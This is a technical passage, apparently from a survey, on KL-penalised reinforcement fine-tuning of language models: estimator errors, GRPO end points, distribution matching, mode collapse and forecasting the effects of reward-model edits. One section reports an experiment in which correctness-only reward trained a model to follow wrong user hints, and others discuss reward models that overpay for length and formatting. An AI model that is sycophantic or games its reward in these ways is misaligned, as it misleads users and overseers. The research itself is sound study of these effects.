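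Korbak's thesis also gives a reason to want the base model's influence even if the stronger claim is false. Developers can never be certain that they have the right reward function, and staying close to human text may keep a model's behaviour understandable. Hubinger and colleagues mention the loss of variety after fine-tuning as some evidence against the stronger claim, because a model that had reached the tilted distribution would produce equally good responses in the same proportions as the base model.

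### What the code actually optimises

All of this assumes that the training code follows the gradient of E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), and it often doesn't. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the problem in widely used open-source software. The simplest way to estimate the divergence is to sample a response y from π and compute log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Many programs add an estimate like this to the loss and differentiate it automatically. But the divergence depends on the policy both through the log-ratio and through which responses are sampled, and automatic differentiation accounts for only the log-ratio. For the simple estimate, the expected gradient is then E[∇log π], which is zero, so the penalty adds noise to the update without restraining the policy.

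*DeepSeekMath* used a less noisy estimate, with the extra term π₀(y)/π(y) − 1. The extra term averages zero, but its gradient does not. Differentiating this estimate gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two distributions swapped. Training still pulls the policy towards the base model, but the optimum is now

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

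GRPO also divides its advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun work out where GRPO stops changing the policy, treating each response as one action and leaving out clipping. With large groups, this stationary point satisfies

π(y) · [1 − (r(y) − r̄) / (βs)] = π₀(y)

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the trained policy. This is the optimum for the swapped divergence with βs in place of β. As the policy settles on a few responses, s shrinks and the penalty weakens.

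Solving these equations for the four-response example gives quite different end points.

| End point | β | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1 | 0.220 | 0.599 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| Swapped divergence | 1 | 0.194 | 0.378 | 0.087 | 0.340 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1 | 0.157 | 0.308 | 0.071 | 0.464 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.266 | 0.002 | 0.727 |
| Swapped divergence | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.828 |
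| GRPO, large groups | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.937 |

At β = 1, the GRPO end point gives BB almost six times the probability that the tilted distribution does. At β = 0.25, the swapped divergence leaves about 7% of the probability on the two worthless responses, ten times as much as the tilted distribution, because 1/(λ − r) decreases more slowly than an exponential at low rewards.

Under GRPO, the base model's probabilities can have little effect on the result. Suppose a question has two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and the base model gives the better answer 2% of the time. At β = 1, the tilted distribution raises this to 5%, but the GRPO stationary point is 52%. Vojnovic and Yun prove that, with two answers and large groups, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided the base model gives it any probability at all. At β = 0.04, that is 99.8%.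 Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the GRPO result, but it changes the tilted distribution as much as dividing β by ten would. Vojnovic and Yun also show that the standard form can be recovered by weighting each penalty term by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at sampling, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

Implementations usually compute the penalty one token at a time, which moves them further from the formula. Tang and Munos show that these token-level losses leave out each token's effect on later tokens, so they give at best part of the gradient of the divergence between whole responses. Subtracting the summed log-ratio from the reward, as implementations of PPO and RLOO usually do, avoids both problems when the samples come from the current model.

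These errors matter less when the policy stays near the base model, where the two divergences are almost equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001, the correct gradient and the swapped one achieved similar rewards at each level of divergence. The results differed much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start. The swapped gradient did little to reduce the intended divergence in that experiment.

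*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of the KL penalty by training two models on MATH. Training was often unstable with the simple estimate in the loss, and it collapsed when the less noisy estimate was subtracted from the reward. GRPO's version was stable, but the correct version, which subtracts the simple estimate from the reward, produced better models than GRPO's. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were 16% and 4%. With both stable versions, accuracy on MATH was higher when β was smaller. The correct gradient helps developers who want a penalty, but based on these results they have little reason to use a strong one if they only want a higher score on the training task.

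## Is fine-tuning distribution matching, and to which target?

In the Bayesian model, developers choose a reward and a KL coefficient, and the target, a tilted distribution, follows from them. In distribution matching, developers specify the target distribution first, choose a divergence to measure how far the policy is from it, and then look for an algorithm that reduces that divergence.

### Choosing the target first

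Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), used this approach to control what a language model writes. Their method, *Generative Distributional Control*, accepts constraints on every sample, for example that no text may be offensive, and on the samples as a group, for example that a set percentage must mention women.

Many distributions satisfy a given constraint, and Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For a constraint on the average of some feature φ(y), that distribution is

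p(y) = π₀(y) exp(λ φ(y)) / Z

where λ is the number that gives φ the required average. Suppose half of the responses in the four-response example should open with B, which the base model does only 20% of the time. Then λ = log 4, and the target gives AA and AB a probability of 0.25 each, BA 0.45 and BB 0.05. This is also a tilted distribution, with a reward of 1 for opening with B and a KL coefficient of 1/log 4, or 0.72. But the developer chose the 50% and got the coefficient from it. In ordinary fine-tuning, developers choose the coefficient and find out the percentage afterwards. With no penalty, the same reward would push the share of B openings to 100%.

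To train the policy, they minimise KL(p ‖ π), whose negative gradient is

E[(p(y) / π(y)) ∇log π(y)]

with the average over responses from the policy. This looks like REINFORCE with p(y)/π(y) as the reward. But that quantity shrinks as the policy writes y more often, while an ordinary reward stays the same however often the model earns it. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, distinguished this approach from reward maximisation and used it to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning.

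Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the method to a whole family of divergences,

D(π, p) = Σ p(y) f(π(y) / p(y))

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(π ‖ p), and f(t) = −log t gives KL(p ‖ π). Each choice turns into a policy gradient with its own reward, −f′(π(y)/p(y)). Go and colleagues found no divergence that was best for every purpose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, often beat KL(p ‖ π) by a wide margin.

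### Forward and reverse KL

With p as the target, KL(p ‖ π) is the forward KL and KL(π ‖ p) is the reverse KL. *TMPO* (2026) sets out the difference formally. As the policy's probability of writing a response in the target approaches zero, the term p log(p/π) grows without limit, so the forward KL rules out dropping any response. In the reverse KL, a response with π(y) = 0 contributes nothing. Dropping it still increases the divergence indirectly, because the policy's other responses become more likely than they are under the target, but dropping half of the target's probability adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

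Suppose the target gives AB and BA a probability of 0.5 each, and a network has to choose its two letters independently. The forward KL is smallest when the network gives all four responses a probability of 0.25. This covers both good responses, but half of its samples are AA or BB. The reverse KL is smallest when the network always writes AB or always writes BA, which avoids the bad responses but leaves out one of the good ones.

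*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this contrast depends on the network's limits. If the network can choose its second letter based on the first, it can match the target exactly, and both divergences fall to zero. Language models are flexible enough that the choice of target probably matters more than the direction of the divergence, at least if training gets close to the optimum.

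The direction of the KL divergence still affects training. Developers can sample from the policy but not from the target, so the reverse KL is easier to estimate than the forward KL, which requires reweighting the policy's samples. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the forward KL to train diffusion language models in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*. They gained up to 40 percentage points over earlier reinforcement learning methods, though small batches caused problems that needed separate fixes.

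### What the choice of target changes

Several targets are reasonable even in the four-response example.

| Target | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, conditioned on a reward of at least 1 | 0 | 0.952 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.220 | 0.599 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.266 | 0.002 | 0.727 |
| Proportional to reward | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |

Conditioning keeps the base model's 20 to 1 ratio of AB to BB, whereas tilting changes it to 20 · exp(−1/β). The last row, which does not depend on the base model, is the target of inverse probability scaling. This method divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes it as a remedy for collapse.

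The conditioned distribution has a mean reward of 1.05 and a KL divergence of 0.87 nats from the base model. A tilted distribution with the same mean reward (β ≈ 0.55) has a divergence of only 0.57 nats, but 15% of its responses are worthless. Tilting raises the average reward with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model, while conditioning does the same for ruling out failures. The better target therefore depends on whether the reward is a graded scale or a pass mark.

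In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained towards the conditioned target. They used α-divergences, which interpolate between the reverse and forward KL. On a theorem-proving benchmark in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, their method achieved better coverage than all earlier methods, and they could trade coverage against precision by changing its settings.

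### A target that moves with the policy

Runs with a verifier and no KL penalty have no fixed target of this kind. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives them a moving target, which is the current policy π conditioned on the response being correct. If ρ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the target is π⁺(y) = π(y)/ρ for correct responses and zero for the rest.

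They first consider an ideal update, in which the new policy q maximises expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ q), where π is the current policy. The solution has the same form as the optimum for the swapped divergence, with the current policy in place of the base model. All correct responses have the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change. If a verifier accepts both AB and BB, the ratio of their probabilities stays at 20 to 1 however far the success rate rises.

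The forward KL to the moving target takes one line to compute:

KL(π⁺ ‖ π) = Σ π⁺(y) log(π⁺(y) / π(y)) = log(1/ρ) = −log ρ

Minimising it therefore means maximising the logarithm of the success rate. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, had reached the same objective from maximum likelihood, the standard principle of supervised learning, and called the method MaxRL. They expand the logarithm as

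log ρ = −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2 − (1 − ρ)³/3 − …

The first term is the success rate minus a constant, so ordinary reward maximisation is a first-order approximation to MaxRL. The approximation is good when ρ is near 1 and poor on hard prompts.

MaxRL requires only a small change to the REINFORCE code. It divides the sum of the successful samples' gradients by the number of successes instead of the total number of samples. With N samples, this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first N terms of the series, so more sampling improves the objective itself as well as reducing noise. The methods differ in how heavily they weight ∇ρ for each prompt.

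| Success rate on the prompt | Ordinary reward maximisation | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

MaxRL with four samples per prompt beat RLOO with 128 when training a small network to solve mazes. On GSM8K with a fixed set of prompts, MaxRL learned more slowly than RLOO and GRPO at first but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data. Tajwar and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, and MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks.

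Huang and colleagues note that for a single prompt, log ρ and ρ have gradients in the same direction. MaxRL shifts weight between prompts and has no term that favours variety among the correct responses to one prompt. Any gain in variety must be indirect, for example because training gives less weight to prompts the model has already mastered.

### How noise narrows the target

The ideal update would never change the mix of correct responses. Real updates use a few samples, and Huang and colleagues show that the sampling noise can itself reduce variety. They begin with self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples as if each had earned a reward of 1. The expected update is zero, but sampling noise makes individual updates nonzero. Suppose a policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, and a noisy step moves the split to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance.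 The average split is still 50–50, but either change lowers the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and the next step starts from the uneven split.

They prove that expected entropy falls at each step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every update the noise could produce. But with two responses and one parameter, their log-odds, entropy is concave only while both probabilities lie between about 18% and 82%. Outside that range, small noise in the parameter raises expected entropy. So in this toy case the theorem explains a drift away from an even split, but not the last stage of a collapse.

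Expected entropy should also fall, under the same condition, when every sample gets a reward of −1, because the expected update is again zero. This prediction is less obvious, since likely responses come up more often and so lose probability more often, which would seem to increase variety. The fall should come through rare but sharp drops, which the researchers observed. In reinforcement learning runs, subtracting a baseline, which reduces noise, also slowed the loss of entropy.

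But entropy can fall without good responses disappearing. Incorrect responses are usually far more varied than correct ones, so entropy falls as accuracy rises. In the four-response example, conditioning on a reward of at least 1 cuts the entropy from 1.12 to 0.19 nats without changing the ratio of AB to BB.

An ordinary KL penalty is 0.87 nats for that harmless move. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, KL(π⁺ ‖ π₀⁺), which compares the policy with the base model on correct responses only and is zero in this case. The code computes log(π/π₀) for each correct sample, subtracts the average over the correct samples, and penalises what remains. It does not penalise incorrect samples.

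They tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the variety of correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher, even over 20 passes through the data. Training without a penalty gave the best accuracy on problems like those in the training set but did badly on much harder ones. The test covered only one small model and one training set, and the conditional penalty still had some downside because updates to one response also change others.

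### Is the collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution of the KL-penalised objective, so better exploration or more compute would not prevent it. Their argument uses the ratio of two responses under the tilted distribution:

log[π\*(y) / π\*(y′)] = log[π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] + (r(y) − r(y′)) / β

When two responses have different rewards, a small β strongly favors the one with the higher reward. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that the base model produced equally often. When the rewards are equal, as with two correct answers under a verifier, their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the base model, whatever the value of β.

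*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every response the base model can write keeps a non-zero probability. That is true, but the probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the four-response example at β = 0.04, the optimal policy writes AB so rarely that no user would ever see it.

Swapping the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under β KL(π₀ ‖ π) also preserves the base model's ratio between equally rewarded responses. They also prove that the gradient of this penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the intuition that minimising a forward KL makes the policy cover the whole target does not apply here. The forward penalty has not performed better in experiments either. In *Future-KL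 Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual reverse KL worked better for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports steadier learning but lower final performance when a forward KL kept the policy close to the one that had generated the samples.

Their own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It picks an anchor z among the good responses, usually the one that the base model writes most often, and gives every other good response y the reward

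r(z) + β log[π₀(z) / π₀(y)]

This exactly cancels the base model's preference. With β = 1 and a threshold of 1, AB keeps its reward of 1, BB's reward rises from 2 to 4.0, and they each end up with a probability of 0.395.

In one test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. In a chat experiment, MARA produced more varied wording than GRPO and RLOO and scored higher on a separate reward model, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

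The test with 1 and 2 also shows a gap in the argument. With equal rewards, the optimum preserves the base model's ratio, so it should keep the base model's variety among correct answers. The objective explains why training doesn't promote the rarer answer, but not why that answer vanishes. Sampling noise is a plausible cause.

### Matching a distribution on purpose

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present their method as a move from maximising reward to matching its full distribution. The target is π₀(y) exp(b r(y)) / Z with b = 15, and the divergence is the reverse KL. This is the ordinary KL-penalised objective with a coefficient of 1/15, or about 0.067. FlowRL differs mainly in how it gets there. It trains a small network to estimate log Z and minimises

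(log Z + log[π(y)/π₀(y)] / |y| − b r̂(y))²

where r̂ is the reward normalised within its group, as in GRPO. The division by length |y| stops the gradients from exploding, but it also changes the target. Setting the loss to zero gives log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = |y| (b r̂(y) − log Z). If two responses of 1,000 tokens differ by 1 in r̂, the target moves their log-odds by 15,000 nats instead of 15. Among responses of equal length, that is practically conditioning on the highest reward.

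With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. Removing FlowRL's correction for out-of-date samples lowered the smaller model's score by 8.9 points to 26.7%, a larger difference than its 3.1-point lead over GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of FlowRL's solutions to AIME problems almost twice as high as PPO's, but it rated all the responses, so some of that variety may be among wrong answers.

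*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, matches the share of responses in each of several categories, which is easier to measure. For a category with target share P\* and current share P, the reward is P\*/P − 1 under the forward KL and log P\* − log P under the reverse KL. The paper also tries the Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error, and adds each of these rewards to the usual reward for correctness.

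The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming problems in five programming languages. Supervised training first brought each language's share of the answers close to equal. Training on correctness alone then moved the model mostly to Chinese on GSM8K, to Spanish on MATH and back to Python on the programming problems. Every MaD-RL run with an equal-shares target stayed closer to equal shares than the best correctness-only run. These MaD-RL runs were 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate, partly because the model is better in some languages than in others.

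No divergence was best throughout. When the task was only to spread answers over five options, such as the five oceans, the forward KL gave the closest match. When correctness also counted, the reverse KL did best in five of six cases. In some runs, a category fell to under 2% of responses. In theory, the forward KL's reward for a category grows without limit as the category becomes rarer, but only responses that the model samples can receive it. If a category has a 2% share, a group of 16 responses contains none of it 72% of the time.

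### Does a description that covers everything predict anything?

Huang and colleagues put pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, distillation, reward maximisation and MaxRL in a single table of targets and divergences. Any training run trivially matches the distribution it ends with, so this scheme is informative only if the target is fixed in advance and the run could fail to reach it.

By that standard, the moving target makes a prediction, and the Meta experiments count against it. An ideal update preserves the mix of correct responses to each prompt, so a model that starts with five languages in nearly equal shares, and is about equally accurate in each, should keep those shares nearly equal, but they drifted when training rewarded only correctness. Differences in accuracy between languages may explain part of the drift, and updates on one prompt also affect others, but the target includes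 neither effect. The description was still useful as a baseline that let the researchers see the drift.

Some developers may not need a target distribution. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that most question-answering systems only have to produce one good answer. An olympiad problem has a huge number of correct solutions, many of which differ only in wording or punctuation, and a model doesn't need to match how often each one appears. The paper also proves that maximum likelihood can fail to learn from correct examples where a method that models only which answers are correct succeeds. The argument is weaker when developers draw many samples, for example to generate training data or search for a proof.

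Without a KL penalty, the moving target π⁺, like the plain reward, does not determine which always-correct policy a run reaches, because π⁺ equals π for every such policy. The result depends on the base model, the noise and when training stops.

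## Does training reach the distribution the theory predicts?

KL-penalised training would converge to the tilted distribution if it ran long enough. A learning-dynamics model instead describes how each update changes the policy. Both predict the same initial direction of change, but they differ on how far the policy moves and what determines that distance, so experiments can distinguish between them.

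### One law for the path and the end point

Consider a family of distributions that starts at the base model and becomes more and more tilted towards reward as a number s grows:

π_s(y) = π₀(y) exp(s r(y)) / Z(s)

At s = 0 this is the base model, and at s = 1/β it is the optimum of the penalised objective. Differentiating log π_s(y) with respect to s gives r(y) − E_s[r], where E_s is the average under π_s. Now take any feature f(y) of a response, such as its number of headings. The average of f changes at the rate

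dE_s[f] / ds = Σ π_s(y) f(y) (r(y) − E_s[r]) = Cov_s(f, r)

For small s, the total change is therefore about s · Cov(f, r). A feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in responses with above-average rewards, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

The same law describes the policy's path during training. An idealised update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η A(y)), where η is the learning rate and A the advantage, and then renormalises. Without a KL penalty, n such updates lead to π_s with s = ηn. The equilibrium and the path therefore differ only in the factor that multiplies the covariance. This factor is 1/β at equilibrium, however long training took, but early in training it is about the learning rate times the number of steps, whatever the value of β.

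In the four-response example, reward has a covariance of 0.255 with ending in B and −0.048 with opening with B. At β = 1, the law predicts exactly these changes, and the true changes are 0.261 and −0.019. At β = 0.25, it predicts that the share of responses opening with B will fall from 20% to under 1%, but the share rises to 73%. The prediction fails because the covariance changes along the way. At first, an opening B nearly always leads to the worthless BA, but the covariance turns positive once BB is more common.

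### The Price equation

George Price published an exact version of this law in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for a language model. Let ω(y) be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, so the change in the average of f is

E[ω f] − E[f] = Cov(ω, f)

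with all averages under the old policy. If the update also changes the measurement itself, from f to f′, there is a second term, E[ω (f′ − f)]. Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. Properties of the text have no transmission term, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Measurements of a network's internal activity can have one, since training may change how the network represents the same thing.

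The Price equation holds for any update that only reweights responses the old policy could produce, whatever the algorithm. Substituting ω ≈ 1 + η(r − E[r]) for the weight on each response recovers the covariance law. But ω is known only after the update, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

Their main experiment measured sycophancy in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model answered arithmetic questions with four answer options, and each prompt included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right between runs, from 10% to 90%. They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when the hint suggested a different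 wrong one.

After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The effect was near zero with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. This makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information. The summed Price terms came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

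That agreement mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough responses, because the equation is an identity. The more interesting result is that rewarding only correct answers produced a model that copies wrong answers. The name "hitchhiking" is slightly misleading, because in the researchers' analogy a widowbird's long tail is only a sign of fitness, whereas copying a hint that is right 90% of the time does earn the reward.

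Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on GSM8K. They froze the early layers, where they measured the features, to remove the transmission term. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept rising after that. The initial correlation predicted the direction of the change but not how long it would last.

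### Forecasts made before training

A forecast has to replace ω with something available in advance, and the obvious candidate is the reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, did this for a common practical problem. Developers often edit a reward model because it overpays for length or formatting, but they learn whether the edit works only after an expensive run. If Δr is the new score minus the old one, the law predicts

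change in f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

where the covariance is among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The factor κ is 1/β at equilibrium and about the learning rate times the number of steps early on.

They needed to change a reward model by controlled amounts, so they retrained it several times on the same 5,997 pairs of responses, changing only the labels. In many of the pairs, one response was a copy of the other with a single feature deleted, such as its list markers. Shifting the labels on these pairs changed how much a response's score drops when only that feature is deleted. Eight edited models had different combinations of large and small drops for four features: headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. A ninth model was a placebo trained to reproduce the original scores.

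The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained using RLOO with β = 0.005. The researchers took six partly trained versions of it and trained each one against each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models, and finalized their forecasts.

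The rival predictor came from the economics of supply. It multiplies the change in the reward for each feature by the covariances among the features. The two predictors agree if the reward model adds up the values of the features, but this reward model did not. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, more than the 0.20 expected if the effects added up.

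The table gives the share of the standardised change that each predictor explained after 200 steps.

| Feature | Covariance with the score change (%) | Feature prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | 71 | 87 |
| List markers | 91 | 66 |
| Length | 84 | 7 |
| All three | 82 | 50 |

Both predictors got the direction right for all 20 changes whose predicted sign was the same at every starting policy. The covariance predictor's advantage came from length. A reward model that gives higher rewards for headings may also give higher rewards for the longer responses that contain them, and a list of rewards for individual features doesn't capture this.

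Wang and colleagues fitted κ to the results, so the 82% figure tests only the relative sizes of the changes. It also excludes two of the eight edits, under a rule set in advance, because 30% and 48% of their responses had reached the length limit. A harder test used three real replacements for the reward model, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 preference pairs. With κ carried over from the first experiment, the forecast predicted the direction of all seven changes correctly and explained 66% of the change. In a further batch trained with GRPO, the covariance predictor explained 75% and the price predictor 55%.

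The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, while 1/β is 200. The policy moved in the direction the equilibrium law predicts, but less than a quarter of the predicted distance.

Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for less time. Wang and colleagues also predicted how each edit would change the gap between the proxy reward and the average score of two stronger reward models. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed effects of the six edits was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A developer who had picked an edit after 30 steps would therefore probably have picked a bad one. The rankings for the three real replacements did not reverse.

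The reversal seems to come from edits that reduced the penalty for headings. After these edits, the policy eventually moved two to three times as far as forecast. In a later test of such edits, the researchers recomputed the covariance at step 400. It had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005, much as the covariance for opening with B does in the four-response example.

### What changing the KL coefficient does

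The two accounts make different predictions about β. Suppose training moves the policy along a single feature, so that π is proportional to π₀ exp(θ f), and the reward model pays a price p for that feature. Following the natural gradient of the penalised objective, which measures distance between policies and not between parameters, gives

dθ/dt = η(p − βθ), so θ(t) = (p/β)(1 − exp(−ηβt))

At first, θ grows as ηpt, and β has no effect. After a time proportional to 1/β, θ levels off at p/β. If training stayed far from equilibrium throughout, only the initial growth would appear.

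Wang and colleagues raised the penalties on headings and list markers together and trained for 400 steps at three values of β, with a placebo run for each. The table gives averages over three starting policies. The time constant is the number of steps the policy takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its final level. The last two rows give the power of β that each quantity scales with.

| β | Final change in formatting | Time constant (steps) | Initial change per step |
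|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |
| Measured power of β | −0.46 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Power at equilibrium | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The initial change hardly depends on β, as both accounts predict. The change then levels off, so the penalty has an effect that a pure learning-rate account leaves out. But quadrupling β cut the final change by only 47%, not the 75% that the equilibrium law predicts.

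All three curves fit the equation well if β + β₀ replaces β, with β₀ ≈ 0.0065, as if something else in the optimisation were already restraining the policy about as strongly as the penalty. But in a later test, Wang and colleagues got β₀ = 0.0029 after raising β and zero after lowering it, so β₀ is probably specific to particular runs rather than a constant of the algorithm.

The power of −1 also depends on the covariance staying the same as the policy changes. In the four-response example, the share of responses that end in B rises by 0.261 at β = 1 and by 0.573 at β = 0.25. Even at the exact optimum, then, the rise scales with β to the power −0.57 rather than −1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Heading counts can rise further, but a similar effect could explain some of the shortfall. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the simple 1/β law than against the tilted distribution.

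### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

The idealised update raises the probability of the best response at every step, but a real policy gradient might not. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The exact REINFORCE gradient for the score of response y is π(y)(r(y) − J), where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) is its reward, and J is the mean reward. Because of the factor π(y), the score of a rare response changes more slowly than that of a common response with the same reward.

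Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 of the probability is spread thinly over a huge number of responses with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.74.

| Response | Change in log-probability, idealised update | Change in log-probability, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.26 | −0.016 |
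| Second-best | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| Each worthless response | −0.74 | −0.068 |

The changes are per unit of learning rate. Both updates raise the mean reward, but REINFORCE also makes the best response less likely.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that REINFORCE can make a policy's coverage much worse while the mean reward rises. They measure coverage by the average number of samples the policy needs to produce an optimal response (lower is better). For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model needs at most six samples, so drawing a handful of responses and keeping the best would solve it. REINFORCE, even with exact gradients, first increases the number of samples needed until it is exponential in 1/√ε. Getting within ε of the best possible reward, and staying there, then takes a number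 of steps at least proportional to that number.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent training from losing responses. The penalty has to be weak, with β at most on the order of ε, or the optimum would be too far from the best reward. A penalty this weak barely discourages dropping a response. Dropping one that had a sixth of the base model's probability adds only log(6/5), or 0.18 nats, to the divergence, which at β = 0.01 is equivalent to losing 0.0018 in reward. Huang and colleagues show that in their construction the penalty pulls the model back strongly only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

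The tilted distribution is still the unique optimum here, and training eventually reaches it, but may take too long for that to matter. How often this happens in practice is an open question. The theorem concerns a problem chosen to be difficult, with one prompt and a separate score for every response. In a real network, responses share parameters, so learning to write the second-best proof may also make the best one more likely. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in real training because their construction is so simple, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

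### Resetting the reference

Their remedy is a strong penalty towards a reference model that moves. The algorithm trains for a while against the current reference, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, then after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(T r(y) / β)

which is the tilted distribution with β/T in place of β. In the four-response example, four rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one perfect run at β = 0.25. The gap to the best mean reward is then at most β log C / T, where C is the base model's coverage. If C is 6 and β is 1, 180 rounds are enough to bring the gap below 0.01.

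Each round's target policy is close to its starting policy, so training never has to recover a response whose probability is nearly zero. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO with resets and no clipping needs a number of steps that grows as C/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the scale of the features and rewards. The proof assumes that only a final linear layer learns, that the reward is a linear function of the same features, and that the whole response is one action. It also requires each round to come close to its optimum, whereas many developers take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

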